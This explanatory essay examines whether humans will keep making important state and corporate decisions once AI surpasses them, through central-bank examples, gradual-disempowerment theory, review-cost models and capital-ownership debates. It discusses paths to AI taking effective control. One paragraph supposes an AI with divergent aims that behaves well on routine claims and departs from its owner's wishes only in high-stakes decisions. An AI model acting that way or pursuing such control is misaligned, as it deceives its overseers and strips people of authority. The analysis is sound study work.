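# Whether humans will keep making important government and business decisions after superintelligent AI arrives

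## The question and the terms it turns on

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, including strategy and persuasion. Several large companies are trying to build it, which has given new weight to an old question in the study of organisations about who really decides what a government or a firm does. Today some person or group decides whether a government raises taxes, passes a law or goes to war, and whether a firm merges, invests or dismisses staff, usually with a good deal of help. Once machines can do the thinking better, people might keep making these decisions, approve whatever the machines propose, or leave the decisions to them altogether. Some writers consider the same future through demography, and ask whether slow changes in who has children could alter a society before AI does.

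### One interest rate, decided four ways

A central bank is a useful example because its main decision is a number and it is clear who has the right to choose it. In the United States, the Federal Open Market Committee sets the target range for the country's main short-term interest rate. It meets eight times a year and decides by majority vote, as *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (2025) notes. Such a committee could decide alone, decide with advice from an AI, or approve whatever rate the AI proposes. The AI could also set the rate without a vote.

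All modern central banks rely on economic models, but a board can overrule its model, as the Czech National Bank's board did in 2022. Michl (2026), the bank's governor, describes the decision in *Forever Hawkish*. Inflation had peaked at 18 per cent, the bank's key rate stood at 7 per cent, and its main forecasting model implied a rise to 8, 9, 10 per cent or higher. The majority of the seven-member board, including Michl, assumed that the model could be wrong. For example, it did not account for Czech companies that had started to borrow in euros, which weakened the effect of domestic rates. The board kept the rate at 7 per cent, and inflation reached the 2 per cent target in February 2024. This does not prove the majority right, because world prices for goods and commodities eased over the same period, and Michl himself cites an estimate that global factors account for 85 per cent of the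 swings in Czech inflation. But the majority had its own reasons for rejecting the model's output and acted on them.

Michl's bank is now adding AI to its tools, with a machine-learning method that forecasts a range of possible inflation rates as well as the most likely path. Mustacchi (2026) reports in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?* that the European Central Bank already applies machine learning to inflation forecasts. Officials at both banks still vote. But Mustacchi finds the line between supporting a decision and making one less reassuring than it looks, because the more a system influences which trends and risks officials consider, the more it shapes their reasoning.

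Now suppose the AI recommends the rate itself, and its past recommendations have turned out better than the board's hunches. The members vote yes each time. After a while they stop forming their own views, because doing so mostly adds error. This is ratification, which means that a person approves an AI's decision without judging it independently.

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, which is actual control over the decision, whoever holds the formal right. A plainer name for real authority is "effective authority".

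Their model explains why the two come apart even when nobody cheats. A superior holds the right to choose a project, and a subordinate looks for good ones. The superior learns enough to judge the options herself with probability *E*; the subordinate does so with probability *e*. If she knows the options, she picks her favourite, which is worth *B* to her. If only he knows them, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* runs from just above 0 up to 1 and measures how well his interests fit hers. Before she subtracts the cost of informing herself, her expected gain is

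*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

The second term is the rubber stamp. She could veto his proposal at any time, but she approves it because she has no better idea of her own and a blind choice might turn out far worse. If, for example, she understood the options in 10 per cent of cases and he understood them in 95 per cent, she would keep the formal right to decide in every case but determine the outcome in only 10 per cent of them. He would determine it in 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5 per cent, and in the remaining 4.5 per cent neither would know enough to act.

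Aghion and Tirole had human managers in mind, and they list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift control to subordinates. A fast AI adviser could easily produce both. If the adviser were superintelligent, a board might also be unable to learn enough to judge its proposals, however hard it tried. *E* then falls towards zero and the superior's gain shrinks to *eαB*. That gain depends mainly on *α*, which measures how well the system's aims fit the board's, and a board that cannot judge the proposals will struggle to assess that fit.

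Rubber-stamping predates AI. Aghion and Tirole remark that a country's president controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions, and that top executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects. In those cases, people lower in the organization hold the effective authority, but when a board ratifies an interest rate chosen by an AI, perhaps no person does.

So the claim that "humans still decide" can be true in law and false in effect. The board may have the legal power to set the rate, and its members may vote, but the rate is whatever the AI proposed. Voting records can't settle the matter, because a board that checks a proposal thoroughly and agrees leaves the same record as a board that never looked. A better test is whether the members would have voted for a rate half a point higher if the AI had proposed it. If they would have accepted any proposal within a wide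 range, the AI had effective authority within that range. Mustacchi wants banks to keep records that would help an outsider to tell: what the system produced, who reviewed it, what limitations they found, whether anyone questioned or overrode it, and who took responsibility for using it. In Central Banking's *AI accountability in central banks*, lawyers at the International Monetary Fund warn that officials who rely on AI without meaningful oversight may strain the legal protections they now have.

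In the remaining arrangement, people no longer vote on the decision. A columnist at Blockworks, a financial news company, has playfully proposed simulating the great central bankers of the past, letting them set interest rates, and keeping the committee always in session. The simulation that prompted the column was meant only to let policymakers rehearse their decisions. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar simulation, in which AI agents read economic data, debated and voted as committee members. The agents matched 93.75 per cent of the real decisions at meetings in 2023 and 2024, or fifteen out of sixteen at eight meetings a year. The imitation is impressive, but matching the committee's choices, including its mistakes, does not amount to setting rates better than the committee did. The Bank for International Settlements, an umbrella body for central banks, said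 AI should not replace people in setting rates, according to BusinessLive's *Central banks 'must prepare for profound impact of AI'* (2024).

A handover is a deliberate transfer of effective authority from people to AI. (Critics call support for it "handoverism".) A law that gave an AI the power to set the interest rate would be a handover, and it would transfer the formal right to decide as well. But a handover can also leave formal rights unchanged. For example, a board would keep its legal powers if it resolved to approve every proposal the AI made from then on. If the board instead slid into that habit over many uneventful meetings, the transfer would not be deliberate. It would be part of gradual disempowerment, a loss of human influence through many separate acts of delegation, with no revolt by AI.

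### How capable AI is, and how capable it would have to be

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. To a central bank, an AGI would resemble a large extra staff of competent economists, and boards are used to questioning economists. A superintelligence would understand the economy far better than any board member and would also argue better. It might talk a member out of doubting its proposal even if the doubt was sound.

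An essay in Persuasion, an online magazine, rejects the concept of superintelligence. It argues that intelligence is a subjective judgement, like beauty, that it covers many separate competences, and that passing the bar exam does not make an AI fit to practise law. The point about exams is a good one, but the question of who decides does not require a single scale of intelligence. It arises if an AI judges better than officials in the fields relevant to a particular decision, which could happen for interest rates long before or long after it happens for criminal sentencing.

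In late 2026 AI systems are very strong on tasks where a computer can check the answer and noticeably weaker on tasks that require judgement. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published new results on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* that its agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent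 of those that would take four to eight hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes company data of this kind as proof that AI's performance on real work lags far behind what benchmark-based forecasts imply. METR, however, estimates that AI progress at Anthropic now runs at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI, though its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the most informative evidence. No system is generally accepted as superintelligent. An OpenAI researcher claims that the company's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, surpasses top human intelligence "in some domains", but the commentator thezvi, who quotes him in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds the model poor at working out what its user wanted. Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta,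 writes that superintelligence "is arriving", according to Common Dreams, while the Brazilian researcher Fabro Steibel, in Exame's *A IA pode ficar mais inteligente que os humanos* (2026), considers it still fiction.

The weakness in judgement matters directly for the central bank. Developers improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, which trains them by trial and reward and is hard to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. The effects of an interest rate decision come late and are hard to separate from everything else that happens to an economy, which is why people can still argue about whether the Czech board was right. Present systems seem better suited to advising on such decisions than to having their proposals approved with little scrutiny, though that may change.

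### Which decisions count, and three questions about them

People can hand many decisions to machines without losing much. The important ones are those that have high stakes, are hard to reverse, or set the rules for other decisions. A decision can have one of these features without the others. An interest rate decision affects millions of people, but the central bank's committee can change the rate at its next meeting. A decision to start a war can't be reversed in the same way. A central bank's inflation target sets the standard by which every later rate decision is judged.

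Company law already sorts decisions this way. Shareholders leave most choices to directors but, as Aghion and Tirole point out, keep formal authority over a few, such as mergers, changes to the corporate charter and the election of directors. People could divide decisions with AI in the same way, letting it set the interest rate while they set the target. They would remain in charge only if they could still judge what the target was doing to the economy, and could take back control of the rate if they disliked the effects.

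People who discuss this subject often confuse three questions: whether humans *will* keep making important decisions, whether they *could* if they chose to, and whether they *should*. Answering the first requires predicting how boards, ministers and voters will behave when good advice is easy to get but tedious to check.

Whether humans could take decisions back from an AI system depends on their capacity to do so. This includes whether the bank still employs anyone who can produce a forecast with the system switched off, and whether the legislature could pass a law to replace the system and see it carried out. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) emphasize this capacity in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They argue that delegation alone does not permanently disempower people, because they may retain effective decision rights, ways to replace the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement.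 On their account, the loss becomes permanent when no realistic way back remains. This seems the right place to draw the line, but it is hard to observe, because a way back that nobody has tried for twenty years may have closed without anyone noticing.

Whether people should keep deciding is a question about values, which better machines do not automatically settle. During a dispute among AI companies in November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that a society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination, even if rule by AI were more efficient. He compares the efficiency argument to the old case for autocracy. In the same statement, printed in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he also distinguishes AI that governs people from AI that drives a car or designs a drug. But if an AI really did set interest rates better, a country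 that kept the job for its officials would suffer avoidable inflation or unemployment, and some of the people harmed might reasonably object.

The answers can differ. People may believe that they should decide, and be able to, but still end up ratifying AI proposals because the proposals are nearly always fine. Or they may want to start making a decision themselves again and find that nobody remembers how. A poll in which most people reject rule by AI is therefore weak evidence of what their institutions will do.

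### Where birth rates come in

Differential fertility means that some groups, or people with certain traits, have more children on average than others. If the difference persists and children resemble their parents, through genes or upbringing, the make-up of the population shifts over the generations, and so does the make-up of its voters, officials and company directors.

The timescale argument is that technology will transform society before slow demographic or genetic change has a large effect. A human generation lasts about thirty years, whereas Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers as early as 2027, if nobody deliberately slows the work.

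Besides speed, birth rates and AI are connected because the traits of future people can shape how states and firms are run only to the extent that people run them. In the Czech case, it mattered a great deal who sat on the board. The president had replaced almost all of its members within a short period, and the new board declined to raise rates when the bank's model implied that it should. If the old and new boards had only ratified an AI's decisions, the cautious board and the bold one would have voted for the same rate. Their members' characters would still have mattered in determining whether they would ever insist on taking the decision back. If an AI held the decision and people had no way to take it back, even that would no longer matter. The traits of later generations would still matter to their own lives and to one another, but would hardly affect the interest rate.

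## Why competition could move decisions from people to AI

If an organisation that leaves its decisions to AI outperforms rivals run by people, the leaders of those rivals may have to hand over their decisions too or see their organisations shrink, whatever they think about who should decide. Most firms could face this pressure because they have competitors, and most armies could face it because they have potential enemies. A central bank has no competitor that can take its customers, so its board can keep forming its own views for as long as the law allows.

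Six researchers developed this idea into the theory of gradual disempowerment. They circulated it in January 2025 and published it that July as a position paper, meaning a paper written to defend a view rather than to report new experiments.

### Institutions that stop needing people

In *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start from the reasons governments and firms serve people. Some are explicit controls, such as voters' power to dismiss a government and customers' power to spend their money elsewhere. Others did not have to be designed, because no large institution has ever been able to run without people. A ministry needs clerks who will carry out its orders, a firm needs staff who could leave for a better employer, and a ruler who wants to break up a demonstration needs soldiers willing to do it. All of these people can stall, resign, leak documents or refuse. They also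 earn wages, and their spending and taxes give firms and governments a further reason to keep them reasonably content.

AI that does the same work better and more cheaply than people removes the need for them. A firm can replace its staff, then the managers who supervised them, and eventually the executives who chose the strategy. Once the AI is good enough, a person who must approve each decision mostly adds cost and delay. Firms that keep paying for that person lose business to firms that don't, and states that keep people in every chain of command fall behind their rivals in the same way.

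Each of these losses can then lead to others. People who earn a smaller share of the national income have less money for newspapers, campaigns and lawsuits, so they have less political influence. Governments that need them less write rules that suit firms run by AI. AI systems also produce more of what people read and watch, and more of the ideas people encounter may favour further delegation. In an online discussion, one of the paper's authors said the most worrying version is the triumph of the idea that people should hand over as much power as possible, as quickly as possible.

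None of this requires a sudden leap in AI's abilities. But feedback between the economy, culture and the state could also work in people's favour. People start out with the money, the votes and control over the culture, and a critic of the paper has asked why these advantages would not keep protecting one another. Feedback can deepen a loss of influence, but something else, mainly competition in this theory, has to start it. Whether people lose influence therefore depends a good deal on how strong that competition is.

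The evidence so far is limited. A commenter on the forum LessWrong wanted *Gradual Disempowerment* to include more concrete scenarios and more empirical support, but acknowledged that it had some, for example on states that depend on oil revenue.

### Firms, and when checking the machine pays

Few firms will replace human managers with AI in a single step. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that people working alone will first have to compete with teams of people and AI. Such a team's work might reflect its members' values less faithfully than work they did alone, yet the team could still win because it works faster. Important work could then gradually come to reflect people's values less, even while people were still nominally doing it.

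*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt (who used to run Google) and Wang (who now heads AI at Meta), describes how companies might gradually hand decisions to AI. In this scenario, AI systems start with emails and administrative tasks, go on to run complex projects and whole departments, and eventually manage supply chains too large for any person to follow. People who try to oversee them find that business now moves too fast for humans to understand. Replacing the managers then seems inevitable, and people lose authority even if nobody wants to give it up.

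That account makes the process sound smoother than it would be, because firms gain from checking some decisions and lose from checking others. An invented example shows where the line falls. Suppose an insurer's AI settles claims and gets 2 per cent of them wrong. If an employee reviews each decision, the error rate falls to 1 per cent, and each review costs $3. Over 10,000 claims the insurer spends $30,000 on review and avoids 100 errors, so it pays $300 for each error avoided. Review is worth the money only if an error costs more than $300. In general, if the AI errs with probability *p*, the error rate after review is *q*, and a review costs *c*, then review pays when the cost of an error exceeds

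*c* / (*p* − *q*)

Now suppose the AI improves and gets 0.2 per cent of claims wrong, which review cuts to 0.1 per cent. The reviewer still catches half the errors and costs $3, but there are far fewer errors to catch, so the threshold rises to $3,000. The table gives the insurer's average cost per claim, including errors and review.

| Cost of one error | AI with 2% errors, no review | Same AI, with review | AI with 0.2% errors, no review | Same AI, with review |
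|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $2.00 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $3.10 |
| $1,000 | $20.00 | $13.00 | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| $10,000 | $200.00 | $103.00 | $20.00 | $13.00 |

On claims where an error costs $1,000, an insurer that uses the weaker AI and keeps its human reviewers has a $7 advantage per claim over a rival that dismissed them too early. With the better AI, keeping the reviewers puts the insurer $2 behind on each claim. Competition therefore pushes firms towards whichever arrangement is cheaper, and for a while that may well be keeping human reviewers.

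Firms would delegate high-stakes decisions last, because human review of those decisions is more likely to be worth the cost. If a human review costs $300,000 and lowers the chance of a bad merger by one percentage point, it pays for itself when a bad merger would cost the firm more than $30 million, which it easily could. A firm also makes too few mergers to learn whether its AI gets 2 per cent or 0.2 per cent of them wrong, whereas an insurer could learn its AI's error rate on small claims within a few weeks.

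However, high stakes protect human review only while reviewers correct more errors than they introduce by overturning correct decisions. Suppose the insurer's employee catches half of the AI's errors but wrongly reverses 0.3 per cent of its correct decisions. With the weaker AI, review lowers the error rate from 2 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. With the better AI, the same employee doubles the error rate, from 0.2 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. Because review now adds more errors than it removes, it is never worth paying for, and the more an error costs, the stronger the case for stopping it.

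The calculation leaves out legitimacy. Even if an AI would make fewer mistakes, a defendant may want a human judge, and voters may want humans to decide whether to go to war. Ignoring these preferences might later lose a firm customers or lead people to disobey a court.

It also assumes that errors are accidental. An AI whose aims differ from its owner's might settle thousands of claims perfectly and depart from the owner's wishes only in the few decisions that matter to its own aims. A low error rate on past claims would then be weak evidence that it will handle the next large one as the owner wants. A board that expected its AI to have different aims would have reason to spend well over the sums in the table on review, if its reviewers could detect what the AI was doing.

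### States that live on AI profits

Firms that misjudge these costs can go bankrupt. States rarely disappear that way, so the argument about them relies more on money and force.

A government that taxes wages needs its citizens to work, so they can bargain with it by threatening to strike, emigrate or hide their income. If most tax revenue came instead from the profits of a few AI companies, the government could lose most citizens' goodwill without losing much revenue, but it would have to keep the companies happy. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live off income from oil or another resource and often give their citizens little say. This is a tendency with exceptions. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, so institutions that already work may survive a change in where the money comes from. A state that taxed AI profits could still hold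 elections, and voters could still dismiss the government, but the government would have less to lose by ignoring them between elections or by weakening the elections themselves.

Governments have had another reason to keep people content, because soldiers and police officers can disobey. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the question of whether such disobedience would still be possible if military AI controlled dangerous weapons. Competition is also fiercest between militaries. Commanders who compare human operators with faster and possibly cheaper machines will tend to choose the machines, and a government that refuses them may look irresponsible to its own public. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that once rivals have automated their forces, a state that removed AI from its own would endanger itself.

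Hendrycks and colleagues think officials in an AI race might tolerate a risk of losing control above 10 per cent if the alternative were to fall behind a rival. For comparison, they recall that some scientists feared the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, and that the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable probability at three in a million. They have in mind a race to automate AI research, which is a faster and more violent route to losing control than gradual delegation. But an official who would accept a 10 per cent risk is unlikely to insist that a person approve each decision about logistics or targeting.

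### Losing influence and losing everything

The theory covers two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence falls, but their living standards may hold steady or rise. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their own needs and depend entirely on systems they cannot influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in the most extreme version of this outcome to cattle on an industrial farm.

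The British Crown, which came up in the debate about the paper, is a good example of relative loss. Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the name of His Majesty. Centuries ago the monarch had a great deal of control over customs duties and could spend the proceeds. The present King lives very comfortably but has almost no say in either matter. A population that received generous payments from an economy run by AI might be in a similar position. Sienicki and Sienicki write that people could stay numerous and prosperous while permanently losing any real influence over where civilisation goes.

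The computer scientist David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, defended the theory on Rob Wiblin's podcast. Wiblin objects that if people own all the AI systems, they also receive the profits, so in terms of income they have not become disempowered. This objection is strong against absolute disempowerment but weaker against relative disempowerment, since a shareholder can collect dividends from a company whose decisions she neither makes nor understands. It also assumes that people keep their ownership. A worker who loses her savings can go back to work, but a pensioner who loses her pension may have nothing to fall back on, and nearly everyone would be in the pensioner's position if they came to live on dividends or state payments. How well ownership, law and voting would protect them is a large, separate question, but relative disempowerment makes absolute disempowerment easier, because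 people without influence are badly placed to defend their income.

### Dependence that feeds on itself

Besides catching errors, the insurer's reviewers maintain the firm's skill at settling claims by sometimes settling them themselves, or at least thinking them through. The $3 calculation leaves out this benefit too. Once the firm dismisses the reviewers, that skill fades, and taking the work back from AI costs more each year. Each decision to stop reviewing might be sensible at the time, but together they could leave the firm with no choice but to let AI settle its claims.

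Hendrycks and colleagues describe a self-reinforcing dependence on AI. Only more AI can keep up with operations that AI manages, so firms and governments entrust more decisions to it. Eventually people lose the skills they would need to take back control, and nobody can remove AI from essential infrastructure without risking collapse. They compare the result to a power grid, which a country cannot switch off without enormous damage.

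The comparison is apt, but it also shows a gap in the argument. Every rich country depends completely on electricity, yet people still decide who runs the grid, what it charges and which power stations to build, because enough engineers and officials understand it. Hendrycks and colleagues' conclusion follows only if people lose the knowledge needed to supervise AI as well as the skill to do its work, which may or may not happen. Pilots who rarely fly by hand may still know when an autopilot is going the wrong way, but a company's board might not know when a superintelligence is making a bad decision.

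In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) tries to explain why governments would let that knowledge go. Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect dangers that build up unseen. Sahoo expects AI systems that select and rank information to make it worse, because they give priority to whatever provokes the strongest immediate reaction. Officials then move money and experts from prevention to emergencies. An economist hired to forecast slow-moving risks eventually leaves after constant interruptions to help with the latest crisis. With fewer people able to question the AI's recommendations, the government delegates more. The values that people originally built into the system also stay fixed while public opinion changes, and by then the institutions that might have updated them have weakened.

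Parts of this are quite plausible. Governments neglected slow dangers long before AI, and good forecasters quit jobs that don't let them forecast. Sahoo also describes how legitimacy, which slows delegation in some cases, could speed it up in others. A decision by a system with a published objective may look more impartial than one by an official with opinions, especially when the matter is too complex for anyone to check. A formal procedure for challenging the AI could even make things worse if hardly any challenges succeeded, because people would be reassured just by having it.

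The mathematical model adds much less. Sahoo represents people's capacity to contest the AI's decisions by *C*, and the share of decisions that people leave to it by *D*. Capacity changes each year according to

*C*<sub>next year</sub> = *C* × (1 − 0.08*D* − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

If people leave every decision to the AI and never practise, they lose 17 per cent of their remaining capacity each year, and after fifteen years they have about 6 per cent of what they started with. In Sahoo's main scenario, capacity falls past the point of no return after 15 to 20 years. With other rates of decay, this takes anywhere from 8 to 50 years. The equation includes no way for capacity to grow, such as hiring, training or a public inquiry after a disaster, so capacity keeps falling for as long as delegation continues, whatever rates one chooses. Sahoo takes the agreement between scenarios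 as a sign that the conclusion is robust, but the equation guarantees that agreement.

A worse problem with the historical check is that its spending figures don't match the actual federal budget. Sahoo reports that American federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from about 86 per cent of all federal spending to about 52 per cent. If $150 billion had been 86 per cent of the budget, the whole budget would have been about $174 billion, but the United States spent more than $2.5 trillion that year. Sahoo acknowledges that the study covers one country, that the decay rates are very uncertain, and that real institutions sometimes change suddenly. The paper is best read as describing a mechanism that might exist. It gives no good reason to expect a point of no return after 15 or 50 years.

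### Would people not notice?

Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that theories of gradual disempowerment treat the public as an onlooker. He says Kulveit and colleagues include plenty of feedback that makes the risks worse and none that limits them. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike over rules for the use of AI, and some opponents of AI have held hunger strikes or tried to sabotage AI models by corrupting their training data. The workers AI displaces are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than the Luddites were.

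Jedlička thinks fear of advanced AI could transform politics before the AI arrives, and he calls such a transformation a "social singularity". He points out that a prediction of disempowerment might prove false because people act to prevent it. He also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union, China and the United States have very different rules and institutions. That divergence would make it less likely that people are disempowered in the same way worldwide.

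He is surely right that people would resist, but it is less clear that resistance would keep decisions in human hands, and his own examples are not encouraging. The Luddites lost and the looms spread. He partly concedes this when he says that the direct impact of such revolts is often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain a revolution. A government might also keep the most capable models for itself, leaving its opponents to organise with weaker ones.

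People are also more likely to notice losing a job than losing influence over decisions. The Luddites and the screenwriters were defending their livelihoods. When a board stops forming its own views, its minutes can look the same as before. Public anger is therefore likely to concentrate on jobs and income, and a government could calm much of it with generous payments. Jedlička himself lists redistribution among the measures that might prevent conflict. Such payments would leave people comfortable but might do nothing to restore their influence over decisions.

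One paper uses the British monarchy to illustrate how formal power can outlive effective power. A critic replied that monarchs did not drift out of power. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II was deposed, and Louis XVI was guillotined; after that, other kings found it wise to give way peacefully. This history supports the critic's view that people who hold power usually notice when somebody is taking it and fight back, although all three of those kings lost.

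Jedlička does not claim to have refuted the theory. He accepts that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest interrupted them, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. Such a delay matters a good deal if skills decay in the meantime. People who took back control in the fifth year would find experienced staff to run things, but by the fortieth there might be none left.

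### Monopolies, regulated industries and dominant states

People could more easily keep making decisions themselves where competition is weak, because they wouldn't fall behind a rival by doing so. In the insurance example, an insurer that kept its human reviewers for $100 claims spent $2 more per claim than its rival. A monopolist could pay that $2 indefinitely. Its owners might still choose to replace the reviewers to save money, but competition would not force them to. Where there is little competition, some other motive would have to explain why a firm delegates to AI, such as greed, convenience or an honest belief that the AI decides better.

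Regulation can have a similar effect in a competitive industry. If the law required every insurer to have an employee review each claim, all of them would pay the $3 and none would gain by dropping it. The rule would fail if customers could buy cheaper policies from a country without it, or if the employees approved everything. Regulation can protect a local service, such as a court or a water company, from competition much more easily than a manufacturer that exports. Jedlička's point about diverging countries therefore depends on how exposed each country is to foreign competition. Europe could keep human judges whatever China does, but keeping human managers in its car industry might be harder.

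The theory is hardest to defend when one state or company dominates. The critique *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that governments would have less reason to look after citizens whose work they no longer needed, but it expects this to concentrate power in a few people, such as owners, executives and officials. If only a handful of states and AI companies dominate, and their AI systems do what their leaders want, it is unclear why those leaders would lose power too. This seems to be the best objection to the claim that all of humanity would be disempowered. Everyone else would still lose power, but humans would keep making the important decisions.

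The paper predicts that a government's AI systems will serve the state as an institution rather than whoever leads it, and that leaders would end up approving what the systems proposed. It argues that officials and citizens would fight any attempt to make the systems obey the president personally, because that would make the president something close to a dictator. Critics reply that leaders who saw their influence slipping would have the systems' aims changed. Whether they could do so depends on how early they noticed, and on whether the officials and engineers who could make the change still understood the systems well enough.

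Leaders might also knowingly accept losing control. A ruler could take a deal in which he stays rich and powerful for the rest of a very long life and his AI does as it pleases afterwards. If some leaders took such deals and gained an immediate advantage, others would feel pressure to follow.

A state that gains dominance in AI may not keep it. In 2026 the United States and China are each other's main rivals in AI, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that any state bidding for sole control of superintelligence would invite sabotage from the others. That state would still be competing, so it would still be under pressure to delegate decisions to AI. Two rivals could in principle agree to keep people in command, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that human authority, even on the enemy's side, may be safer for everyone than unchecked machines.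 But such an agreement would be hard to verify, because a satellite that can count missile silos can't show whether a general thought about an order before approving it. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that even a treaty to halt dangerous AI development would hold without verification, because each side would fear that the other was working in secret.

Critics of the theory of gradual disempowerment expect that leaders with trustworthy AI advisers would ask what a proposed arrangement would lead to, and would reject it if told that people would lose all influence. Duvenaud partly agrees. He describes gradual disempowerment as perhaps a subset or an extension of the problem of getting AI to do what people want, and he accepts that at some point AI systems loyal to one person or organisation would start working on it for them. But good advice may be hard to act on. An honest adviser might tell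 citizens that they were losing influence and that only drastic government reform would stop it, and then decline to help them destabilise that government. It might also tell a company's directors that they would be wise to take back their decisions, but that their competitors would ruin them within a year if they did.

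## What could keep people in authority

Ownership, honest advice from AI, a political right to decide that does not depend on skill, and limits on the technology could each keep people in authority despite competition. For example, even if competition prevents a company's directors from taking decisions back from AI, people who own the AI systems and whatever those systems earn might be able to replace the directors, change the company's aims or sell it.

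### Owning the machines

Today an AI system can't own shares or land, so whatever it earns goes to a person, a firm or a state. People could therefore stop working, live on the profits of an economy run by AI, and still elect the boards of the firms that pay them. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* gives a reason to expect their wealth to last. If AI did all the work, including founding companies, nobody could overtake the existing owners by working hard or starting a business. Everyone would also have an equally good AI investment adviser, so all capital would earn the same return and each person's share of the total would stay roughly the same.

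In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge (2024) expects people to lose their share anyway. His main evidence is the fate of the landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small class of landowners held almost all capital and controlled politics. Factories, canals and railways required enormous investments, which should have favored the landowners because they had the capital to invest. Within 100 to 200 years, however, they had become a minor force at best, even in many countries where the change was peaceful.

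Millidge gives several reasons why existing owners can miss out on new wealth. Much of the wealth from industrialization came from new firms and from kinds of capital that had barely existed before. Many industrialists borrowed a little to buy one factory or mine and paid for the next out of its profits, so outsiders had few chances to buy a stake. Investors have a similar difficulty today, because index funds hold large established companies and nobody can buy shares in every start-up. Owners also struggle to charge each customer the full value that customer gets from their property. A landlord who has always rented to farmers knows how much wheat a field yields but not how much a factory on it would earn, so he charges the going rent and the industrialist keeps the extra profit. If AI agents could keep gains like these, they would build up their own capital and reinvest it.

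A simple model shows how quickly such losses could add up. Suppose people start with all the capital. In the time the economy takes to double, their capital would double too if they kept everything it earned. If they keep only a fraction *c* of those gains and AI keeps the rest, their capital grows by a factor of 1 + *c*, and after *n* doublings their share of the total is

((1 + *c*) / 2)<sup>*n*</sup>

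The table gives the result after ten doublings, when the economy is 1,024 times its original size.

| Fraction of gains people keep | Their share of all capital | Their wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 974 times |
| 90% | 60% | 613 times |
| 50% | 6% | 58 times |

Millidge guesses that established owners now capture less than half of new value, which would put people in the bottom row or below it. He accepts that they would still be far richer than before, and thinks most people might live better than today's billionaires while human control of the economy shrinks towards nothing.

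But the model depends on AI being able to keep what people lose. Like the landowners they overtook, the industrialists were people and could own property. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Millidge's essay points out that AI has no property rights under the present system, and that Millidge seems to assume AI would have the leverage to change this. If the law held, any gains one owner missed would go to another human owner, and the human share would stay at 100 per cent. Another commenter argues that people would keep most of the capital if AI systems that serve their owners faithfully could compete with those that don't. It would be as if the share of industrialists and workers devoted to enriching the aristocrats had equalled the aristocrats' share of the capital.

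These replies seem sound for humanity as a whole, but they offer little to most people. Trammell notes in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the sultan of Oman can buy a direct stake in Elon Musk's company xAI, but ordinary Americans can't do so through their workplace pensions. He argues that once AI has automated all work, a global and highly progressive tax on capital may be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich become far more generous than they have ever been.

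Millidge's best point is that people could lose practical control of companies to AI managers long before they lost their majority of the shares. Shareholders already have little control over the companies they own. Someone with a small stake in a thousand firms has no reason to study any of them closely, while the managers know their own firm well and work on it full time. This gap in knowledge would be much wider if the managers were AI systems that thought faster than the owners and worked in industries the owners didn't understand. Faithful AI managers wouldn't steal from the owners, but the owners would still be approving decisions they couldn't judge.

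Some commenters on the essay dispute the history, because the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others reply that we notice only the families that survived. But even a very rich duke has no particular say in what steelworks produce. Ownership could well keep people comfortable, and could let them set a company's broad aims, but it is a weak way to keep them in charge of its decisions.

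### Advisers people can trust

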